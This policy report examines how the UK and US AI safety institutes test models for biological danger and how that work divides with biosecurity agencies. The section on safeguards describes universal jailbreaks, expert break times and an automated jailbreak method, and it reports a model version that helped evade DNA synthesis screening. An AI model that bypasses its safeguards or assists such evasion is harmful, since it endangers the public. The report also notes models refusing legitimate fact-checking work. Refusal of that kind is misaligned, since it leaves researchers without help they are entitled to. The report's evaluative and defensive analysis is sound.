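# The role of AI safety institutes in governing AI-enabled biological risk

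## What are the AI safety institutes, and what have they been asked to do about biological risk?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for serious dangers and advise officials and companies on the results. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. It has had three names in three years, so this report calls it the US center.

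The dangers these bodies test for include, in both governments' view, AI helping people make or use biological weapons. But public health, defence, security and science agencies were handling biological threats long before chatbots existed, and these biosecurity agencies have their own expertise and powers. It is therefore unclear who should lead on AI-enabled biological risk, meaning the chance that AI helps someone cause serious biological harm, on purpose or by accident. An AI institute could lead, share the lead with the biosecurity agencies, or only supply them with measurements.

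### Why AI raises a biological worry

Doing serious harm with biology takes background knowledge, laboratory practice and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and most people who might wish to do harm lack all of these. The worry is that AI makes some of these skills easier to acquire. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that only repeats what is already in a library gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

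Two kinds of AI model are relevant to biological risk. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can explain biology among many other subjects and answer follow-up questions as a tutor would. A biological AI model is a specialised tool trained on biological data. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a public notice from the US institute, defines the class broadly as models that help to analyse, predict or generate "novel chemical or biological sequences, structures, or functions". Its examples range from protein design tools to laboratory platforms that run experiments on their own. Such tools speed up drug discovery and the development of medical countermeasures, but the institute was concerned that someone could also use them to design agents that are more harmful or that evade existing biosecurity checks.

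Roughly, a general-purpose model may let more people do what experts can already do, while a biological AI model may let experts do things they currently can't. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot operates a specialised tool for a user. NIST also asked about that arrangement, including setups where linked models run an automated laboratory without a human in the loop.

Accidents deserve separate attention because safeguards against misuse, which make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, do little to prevent them. These safeguards are designed to catch bad requests, but a well-meaning scientist can ask an honest question and get back a hazardous design. The 2024 notice asked how to reduce "both intentional and unintentional misuse", and how to evaluate models that people build for legitimate purposes but that may still produce harmful designs.

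### Four jobs

"Owning" AI-enabled biological risk can mean leading on some or all of four jobs: measuring the risk, setting rules, enforcing them, and responding to harm. Much of the argument over the institutes comes from confusing these meanings.

When a developer is about to release a new chatbot, measuring means finding out how much uplift the model gives a novice and whether its safeguards hold. This is called pre-deployment testing when an outside body does it before the public release. Setting rules means deciding what follows from the measurement, for instance that a model above a certain level must have stronger safeguards. It also covers rules outside the AI industry, such as requiring makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check who is ordering and what they order, which is known as synthesis screening. Enforcing means having the legal power to inspect, fine or block a company that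 ignores the rules. Responding means spotting an outbreak, tracing it and treating the sick if the other steps fail.

The jobs call for different people and different powers. A team of machine-learning researchers and biologists can measure uplift without legal authority if the developer gives them access, but they can't run a hospital system, and they can't fine anyone without a statute.

### What the UK asked of its institute

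The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

Peter Kyle, then the responsible Secretary of State, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later in a written ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). His list of the risks the team works on began with the development of "chemical and biological weapons", ahead of cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work would not cover freedom of speech or decisions about bias and discrimination, and that the new name fitted the priorities the team had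 always had. The biological remit therefore predates the renaming, but the renaming made it more prominent by excluding other topics.

In a letter of the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the Institute would build up "a scientific basis of evidence which will help policymakers" keep the country safe. He also told the Institute to take "a leading role in testing AI models wherever they come ...". Neither document gives it the lead on biological risk as such, and Kyle described a collaboration with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities (those that can be used for both good and harm).

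The AI Security Institute's research agenda gives a little more detail on method but much less on biology. It lists three ways the Institute's findings should have an effect: briefing policymakers in the UK and abroad, turning results into best practices and standards, and acting as an independent technical partner to AI developers. Biology falls under "Dual-use Science", one of six risk areas, and according to a footnote, the document won't cover the details. Cyber misuse, by contrast, gets a page of methods and plans. Secrecy is easy to defend in this field, but it leaves outsiders to rely on the Institute's job adverts in place of a published remit.

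The AI Security Institute's job advert *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* describes a team that studies how AI capabilities in scientific research and in chemical and biological misuse are changing, and how well technical safeguards limit the danger. The team includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning engineers, behavioural scientists and experienced policy specialists. It aims to inform decisions "made by governments and AI developers" rather than make those decisions itself.

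A second advert, for the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a closing date of 6 September 2026, shows that the institute's remit now extends beyond chatbots. The post-holder will evaluate specialised biological models, including tools that generate new designs, and judge whether promising computational results hold up in experiments, with help from outside laboratories where needed. The job also includes working out whether safeguards for these models are feasible. The options listed are access controls, monitoring, detection and changes to the models themselves. UK AISI was therefore still recruiting people to establish what a good safeguard for these models would be, and was not yet ready to require one.

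### What the US asked of its center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the start of November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The institute's first major public step on biology was the request for information of 4 October 2024, the source of the above definition of biological AI models. NIST gave the public until 3 December to comment on five topics: how to assess these models, how to reduce misuse, what happens when models work together, how AI affects existing defences such as synthesis screening, and where research should go next. Under the last topic, it also asked what national AI safety institutes could contribute. NIST proposed no rule, but said the replies might inform the institute's approach to biosecurity evaluations and mitigations.

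President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived with a new name and a different emphasis. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) confirmed in slides that month that CAISI would stay within the agency and be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

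NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the duties that came with the change. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In doing so it "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Naming biosecurity as a demonstrable risk protects the biological work from the charge of chasing speculative harms. But the word "demonstrable" also suggests that a danger should show up in a test before it gets much attention, and nobody can ethically demonstrate the most frightening biological outcomes.

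The White House added tasks in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, whose biosecurity section makes three recommendations. First, institutions that receive federal research money should buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and this should be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. Second, the White House science office should work with government and industry on a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Third, CAISI should build and update national security evaluations of AI with national security agencies and research institutions. The plan names CAISI only in the third recommendation, and the center has no part in the first, which is the one backed by enforcement.

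By December 2025 the center had turned this into a work programme. According to NIST's recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the center had seventeen tasks under the plan, across all subjects. Its biology work covered computational abilities, "including biomolecular prediction and design", and it was looking for biosecurity experts and structural biologists. Like UK AISI, it had expanded its work beyond chatbots to include specialised tools.

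The name changed again after President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), uses the new term and was last modified on 30 September, the day after the order was signed. By 28 October, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) referred to the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

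The order is therefore almost certainly the cause of the change, which most likely came in the four weeks after it, though the exact day is uncertain. NIST seems to have made no separate announcement like Lutnick's in 2025. The new name goes beyond the order, since just replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The biological remit did not change. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), points out that the order takes its definition of SI from the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers the same technologies.

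### What either body can make anyone do

UK AISI is a team inside a ministry and has very little legal power. Neither Kyle's statement nor the research agenda cites an Act of Parliament that creates it, or claims any power to demand a model, issue a binding rule or block a release. It has access to models before their public release because developers agree to provide it. Kyle renamed the Institute and widened its remit through a written statement, and a successor could narrow it the same way.

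The US center is in much the same position. It was set up, renamed and given work through announcements, a secretary's statement and a White House plan, none of them a statute. NIST says leading companies take part "on a voluntary basis". Its technical documents aren't binding either. The latest, a draft on how to evaluate uplift, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. When CAISI got its name, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the challenge for lawmakers was to give it "sufficient resources and authority". They had not given it that authority by the summer of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, describes compulsory testing before release only as part of proposed legislation.

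The administration has meanwhile set up a separate process for examining models before release, but it does not cover biology. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that was weak at hacking but unusually good at virology would not qualify. NIST has a consultative role, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*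 reported in September that they had not released it, so outsiders could not check whether biology had been added.

The US government can still act against a model it fears. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But the Service describes this as the administration's action and does not say that the center has any power to order a suspension.

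The center's dependence on the executive also affects the one job it clearly has. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*, relayed an account from people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The center later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so any such instruction still allowed reports on at least some foreign models. A body in this position may keep measuring biological risk while the public, and perhaps other agencies, see less of the results.

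Set against the four jobs, the two written remits look like this:

| Job | UK AISI | The US center |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the risk | Central task: tests models and safeguards, including specialised biological models | Central task: leads unclassified evaluations, with biosecurity a named priority |
| Setting rules | Advises ministers and drafts best practice; nothing binding | Writes guidelines and helps with voluntary standards; nothing binding |
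| Enforcing rules | No stated power to compel access or stop a release | No stated power to compel access or stop a release |
| Responding to harm | Not in its published remit | Not in its published remit |

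## How do the institutes test models for biological danger, and what have they found?

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, so every test before release starts with a voluntary agreement. The US center announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

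UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic on the same voluntary basis. It agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as the US center did. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

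### From access to release

Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access to the model for a limited period, often with some of the safeguards removed. Testers need a version that answers freely to find out what the model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. They also need the public version to test how well its safeguards work.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually precise dates for a recent round of testing, though SecureBio is a private biosecurity group and not one of the institutes. OpenAI supplied one version of the model with its biological content filters switched off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full safeguards that the public gets. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November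 and delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had less than three weeks for the work. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

In the autumn of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as the US center was then called, and UK AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described their routine (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for problems with the set-up, such as commands that failed because of their formatting. They then adjusted the prompts and software, ran the full set, and wrote up the results. The practice round matters because a badly configured test makes a capable model look incapable. Even so, the institutes expected real users to find better techniques than testers could in the time available.

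The tests vary widely in cost. Question sets are cheap. The model answers hundreds of questions about experiment design or laboratory technique, another model usually marks the answers, and a subject expert checks the marking, as in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Troubleshooting questions test whether the model can explain why someone's experiment failed. In sequence and design tasks, the model uses databases and software to handle DNA or protein data. Experts may also question a model freely to find the limits of its knowledge. Uplift studies cost the most because they need human participants, some of whom attempt a task with the model while others have only the internet.

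The testers then report to the developer, who decides what to do. SecureBio told OpenAI that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the content filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading synthesis screening. OpenAI sent back a version that refused every such request. The versions with full public safeguards had refused all along, so only a tester with special access would have noticed this weakness in an inner layer of defence.

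Neither institute passes or fails a model. In 2024 they warned readers not to treat their results as a sign that a system was safe or fit for release. Developers normally decide whether to release a model, but governments can intervene. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), one such intervention took Anthropic's model Fable offline for about three weeks.

### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both models are now far less capable than the best current models, but the reports are still the most detailed public account of how the US center tests models for biological danger.

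US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. It chose five of the eight categories, which contained 1,166 questions, and compared each model with PhD-level experts and with similar models already on the market. The experts could use outside tools in two of the categories, so US AISI gave the models programming tools for those. Unlike the models, the experts could also skip questions, so US AISI gave them credit for each skipped question equal to the chance of guessing the answer correctly.

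| Task (number of questions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting DNA and protein sequences, with tools (600) | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Planning molecular cloning, with tools (33) | Significantly weaker | Weaker on single answers; level when US AISI took the commonest of 20 answers |
| Understanding and correcting laboratory protocols (108) | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
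| Reading figures in papers (181) | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Reading tables in papers (244) | Similar | Similar |

Both models performed about as well as their competitors. Tools made a clear difference on the sequence questions, where Sonnet outperformed the experts only when it had tools, but almost no difference on cloning. On cloning, o1 did worse than an expert when it answered once and as well as one when it answered 20 times. Since a patient user can ask 20 times, a test that allows only one answer can underestimate what the model can do.

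For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) added a check on the multiple-choice format. US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Scores generally fell for o1 and most of the other models, which suggests that the models had gained some marks by eliminating wrong options. But many of o1's new errors were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379, and the automatic marking gave no credit for near misses, so the gap in understanding is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

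NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests on o1. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, so only US AISI's part of the joint biological work is public. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities translated into real-world risk, and that it would need better question sets and laboratory studies of uplift to find out.

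### What UK AISI found by the end of 2025

In December 2025, UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends across its tests, including those in biology. The report pooled results from two years of tests on more than 30 systems but did not link biology scores to named models.

The institute wrote private sets of open-ended questions, more than 280 each for biology and chemistry, and gave them to models and to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. The experts averaged 38% in biology. Models first beat that score at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to about 60%. On questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, biology experts averaged 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. Every frontier model the institute was testing at the time beat the experts at troubleshooting.

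UK AISI also asked models to write full laboratory protocols and scored the protocols out of ten for feasibility. A score below five meant that an essential component was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. Because AI models did the scoring, the institute had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. From mid-2025, models also gave better advice than experts on questions that included a photograph, such as a novice's question about what had grown in a dish.

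The most relevant figure for policy comes from a UK AISI study that asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean success for about 54% of the AI group, a little under three times the rate. That is still a large effect, but it applies to writing a plan, not carrying it out.

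The institute disclosed much less about laboratory work itself. It said that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It reported no figures or comparison group, and the heavier users may have been more determined to begin with.

Models could find the right genetic sequences in online databases from only a general instruction, but they still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small circle of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. One typical error was joining the pieces in the wrong order. When the UK government (2025) announced the results, it described them as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

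### Which newer models have the institutes tested?

The institutes' publications only partly show which models they have tested for biological danger. UK AISI's 2026 posts on the capabilities of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, are about hacking. The US center reported 40 evaluations but didn't list the models or subjects. OpenAI has said that the center spent more than a year evaluating its models' capabilities, including chemical and biological ones. This makes biology a regular part of the arrangement but doesn't link any result to a particular release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institutes tested every leading model of 2026 for biological danger, though they may well have.

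Private testers fill some of the gap. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described the model, released to a limited group in June 2026, as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability.

UK AISI's newest published work in the field concerns biological AI models. In October 2026 it reported on filtering, which means leaving hazardous data out of a model's training, as a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download. Filtering removed the unwanted abilities without much damage to the rest, but further training might restore what was removed. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), published the same day, introduced a test, built with SecureBio, of whether general-purpose models can reconstruct a biological tool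 from a partial description. Some developers publish only such a description and keep a powerful tool private, which offers little protection if a model can rebuild it. Neither a chatbot quiz nor an examination of the original tool would detect this ability.

### Bought-in benchmarks

The US center buys much of its biological expertise from outside suppliers. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, an award notice from August 2025, named five: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Together they can receive up to $3 million over a first year and as many as four one-year extensions, which is not much for work that could include laboratory trials.

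Signature Science (2025), a consulting firm with a long record in government threat work, said CAISI would use industry expertise to test both general-purpose and specialised biological models before release. The firm's own services include laboratory uplift studies and exercises in which its experts play the attacker. CAISI has its own chemical and biological team to build benchmarks, run evaluations and interpret them, though by the end of September 2026 the team was not hiring. The pool of specialists is small, and one organisation, SecureBio, tests models before release, supplies CAISI and builds evaluations with UK AISI.

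The first benchmark from the center's separate partnership with the data company Scale AI covers chemistry, at the government's request. DualChem, released in October 2026, has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop reported that Scale ran it on about 30 models, which got roughly half the answers right, and that the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. DualChem can't show whether the same pattern holds in biology, where developers have put more work into safeguards.

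### Finding holes in the safeguards

Both institutes bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, often with techniques that were already public. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found what it calls universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are attacks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Breaking the safeguards had nevertheless become much harder. UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a known technique, but the second took more than seven hours and required a new one. Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, and the same model's safeguards often failed much faster on other subjects. Models that anyone can download remain hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.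 In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best defended systems, so hours of expert work may soon stop being a reliable measure of a safeguard's strength.

Developers act on these findings. OpenAI said its work with the two institutes included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that quickly fixing the vulnerabilities had made its products safer. Finding such vulnerabilities may be the most useful thing the institutes do at present, because fixing them improves the safeguards even if no one can say how dangerous the underlying model is.

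### Test scores and real danger

It is harder to determine how dangerous a model is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the literature on what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, including some at Signature Science, and admires the people doing this work. Strict safeguards also hindered his own work, as nearly all the AI models he asked to check the facts in his draft refused because of the subject.

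One reason for the gap is that many benchmarks test what is easy to grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers LAB-Bench much less informative about biological risk than the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions test the tacit, practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab. A model can do well at reading tables in papers, as both models did in 2024, and still be unable to help someone work out why their cells keep dying.

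Models have also outgrown many of the tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many tasks no longer separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risk. An average score can therefore stay flat while performance on those tasks improves.

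US AISI pointed out in 2024 that question sets are most informative when a model falls well short of trained experts. A model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult procedure. Models now beat the experts on UK AISI's questions, so the results no longer offer that reassurance, and still higher scores would add little.

Developers have begun to use harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights an OpenAI test in which the model predicts the results of experiments that seven academics have run but not yet published, so it can't have seen the answers. In another, the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests are better proxies for scientific skill, but they still measure it only indirectly.

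*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating every evaluation like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets the stricter standard that a test should identify who the attacker is, what tools that person already has, and which obstacle the model removes. LAB-Bench fails this standard because it involves no attacker. UK AISI's protocol study comes much closer because it had an internet-only group for comparison.

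Uplift studies are therefore the natural way to answer the sceptics, and those done on computers provide strong evidence. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, found that novices with AI consistently outperformed novices with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Laboratory studies go further because they include practical errors, such as spilled samples and misread instruments, that a written test leaves out. OpenAI has said it is investing in laboratory studies that use harmless stand-in tasks.

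They do narrow the gap, though I would not expect them to close it.

A harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one it stands in for, and a study of novices provides little evidence of what an expert could do with a specialised design tool. Trials that recruit novices and follow them through weeks of laboratory work also take longer than evaluators may get with a new model. SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. Unless developers allow much longer access, laboratory results will usually arrive after a newer model has replaced the one tested, and the institutes will have to judge the newer model from quicker and weaker tests.

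## How is the work divided between the institutes and the biosecurity agencies?

No single body leads on AI-enabled biological risk in Britain or the United States. The institutes measure what models can do, while other bodies know who the likely attackers are, inspect laboratories, investigate suspects and contain outbreaks. Most of these bodies have legal powers that the institutes lack. Britain's arrangement changed considerably in October 2026, when MI5 and then the Cabinet Office announced new bodies within a fortnight of each other. The United States has more agencies involved, and it is less clear which of them still work together.

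### UK AISI's partners

When Kyle renamed the Institute in February 2025, he said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, on models' dual-use scientific abilities. Dstl has studied defence against chemical and biological weapons for decades, and has secure laboratories and staff cleared to see intelligence. Its scientists can often tell whether a model's alarming answer is correct, and whether it would matter if it were, when an AI researcher may not be able to. UK AISI has early access to models and knows how to get the best performance out of them. Kyle did not say which organisation would make the final decision if they disagreed.

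MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence service, knows more about who might try to use AI to make biological weapons. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, its director general, Ken McCallum, said his greatest worry about AI misuse was that terrorists might use it to make such weapons, perhaps from entirely new pathogens (Al-Monitor, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but that the biological misuse McCallum worries about has not happened yet.

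In the same speech, McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre. It is part of MI5 and draws on experts from UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and threats from hostile states. McCallum said this one would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

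Under this arrangement, UK AISI contributes evidence and MI5 makes the combined judgement. The Institute can report that a model helps novices to plan a laboratory procedure, and MI5 can add whether anyone dangerous is trying to do so, which the Institute cannot find out. It seems sensible for MI5 to make the judgement, but a single official view can hide disagreement. If the Institute's scientists think the centre has misjudged a biological danger, ministers may never hear that, and the public almost certainly won't.

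Intelligence matters even more if the most likely attackers are not novices. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes from the Guardian, considers well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She adds that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers. UK AISI's published uplift study, however, compared non-experts with and without a model. If Lentzos is right, the Institute needs Dstl and MI5 to tell it what a capable group already has before it can estimate what a model would add.

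The Institute's connection to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which detects and responds to outbreaks, is less visible. UKHSA appears mainly in the new biosecurity initiative described below, as a user rather than an evaluator of AI.

The Institute's own place in Whitehall may also have changed. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the Prime Minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table. The government published the speech under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is not the department Kyle ran. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave UK AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without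 anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for UK AISI because the first four inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas the Institute's hundred or more technical experts need a developer's agreement to see its model.

The legal changes the government is considering lean towards cyber security. The Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes possible additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. These include ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It is unclear whether the new reporting would cover a case in which a chatbot nearly helped someone build a weapon.

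### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government has given biosecurity more prominence in its funding than in its legislation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, compared with £130 million for the package's two main cyber-defence schemes. The initiative will spend £65 million on strengthening biological surveillance and developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, for priority pathogens, and £100 million on creating an AI Biosecurity Lab.

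The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes its autonomy will let it move as fast as a private company. Its mission is to help the UK "understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats", but it will start with the narrower tasks of spotting emerging threats earlier and speeding up the development of countermeasures. It will therefore begin by using AI against outbreaks of any origin, including natural ones as well as those that AI helped cause.

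OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million in non-cash support. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and look to provide access to its Gemini and specialised science models. Basecamp Research, a London company, will share its biological AI models and expertise.

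The lab's public partners are UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency, which handles diseases of livestock and crops. The medicines regulator will work with it on preparing for health emergencies and regulating AI-designed medicines. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the announcement gave no director, site, start date or spending period for the £100 million. Without a spending period, the lab's annual budget and likely size are unclear.

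UK AISI remains responsible for testing AI models. The Treasury gave it a separate £120 million to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards, and neither announcement gives the lab a role in examining models before release. So UK AISI measures how much models add to the danger, while the lab uses models to reduce the harm from biological threats in general.

The division may not stay that clear. The lab's mission includes "understand" and "prevent", and its research is meant to cover risks that AI makes possible. Meanwhile, UK AISI has begun to evaluate specialised biological models, the same kind of tool that Basecamp will lend to the lab. Two publicly funded teams could end up studying the same protein-design model, one to see how useful it is and the other to see how dangerous it is. They would learn a lot from each other if they talked. They will also compete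 to hire the few people who understand both machine learning and pathogens.

### Taking help from the companies under test

UK AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same two companies now account for up to two-thirds of the lab's headline £300 million. This creates a possible conflict of interest for the government, though not an obvious one for the lab.

Suppose that UK AISI finds a serious weakness in a model's biological safeguards while the lab is halfway through a vaccine project that runs on that model. Ministers would want the lab to fix the weakness, and perhaps to withhold the model until it had, but they would also want the project to continue. Officials could feel pressure to soften the finding even if nobody threatened them. UK AISI's biology reports already omit model names, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the Institute had done so.

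Giving the help as credits deepens the dependence, because the lab can spend OpenAI's credits only with OpenAI. If the lab builds its disease-surveillance software around one company's models, switching suppliers when the credits run out will take time and money. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value.

There are reasonable answers to the concern about a conflict of interest. The lab doesn't judge the companies' models, and UK AISI's £120 million is public money. Defenders need the best models available, and without the credits the lab would have to buy access from the same few suppliers. The lab also has several partners, and the government intends to add philanthropic funding. The Treasury's description of the credits as a "vote of confidence" in British leadership is a weaker answer because it doesn't address the conflict.

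I think the arrangement is defensible as long as the two bodies stay separate, but the risk would grow if the lab later took on testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies the same principle to AI testing in the United States. It favours federally funded research centres as assessors partly because they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would test. By that standard, the lab would be a poor choice of tester even if its scientists were very good.

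### The American agencies

The US center's main link to the biosecurity agencies began as the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. The taskforce brought together the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Its subjects included biological and chemical security, nuclear security and cyber security. Members were to lend expertise and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint assessments.

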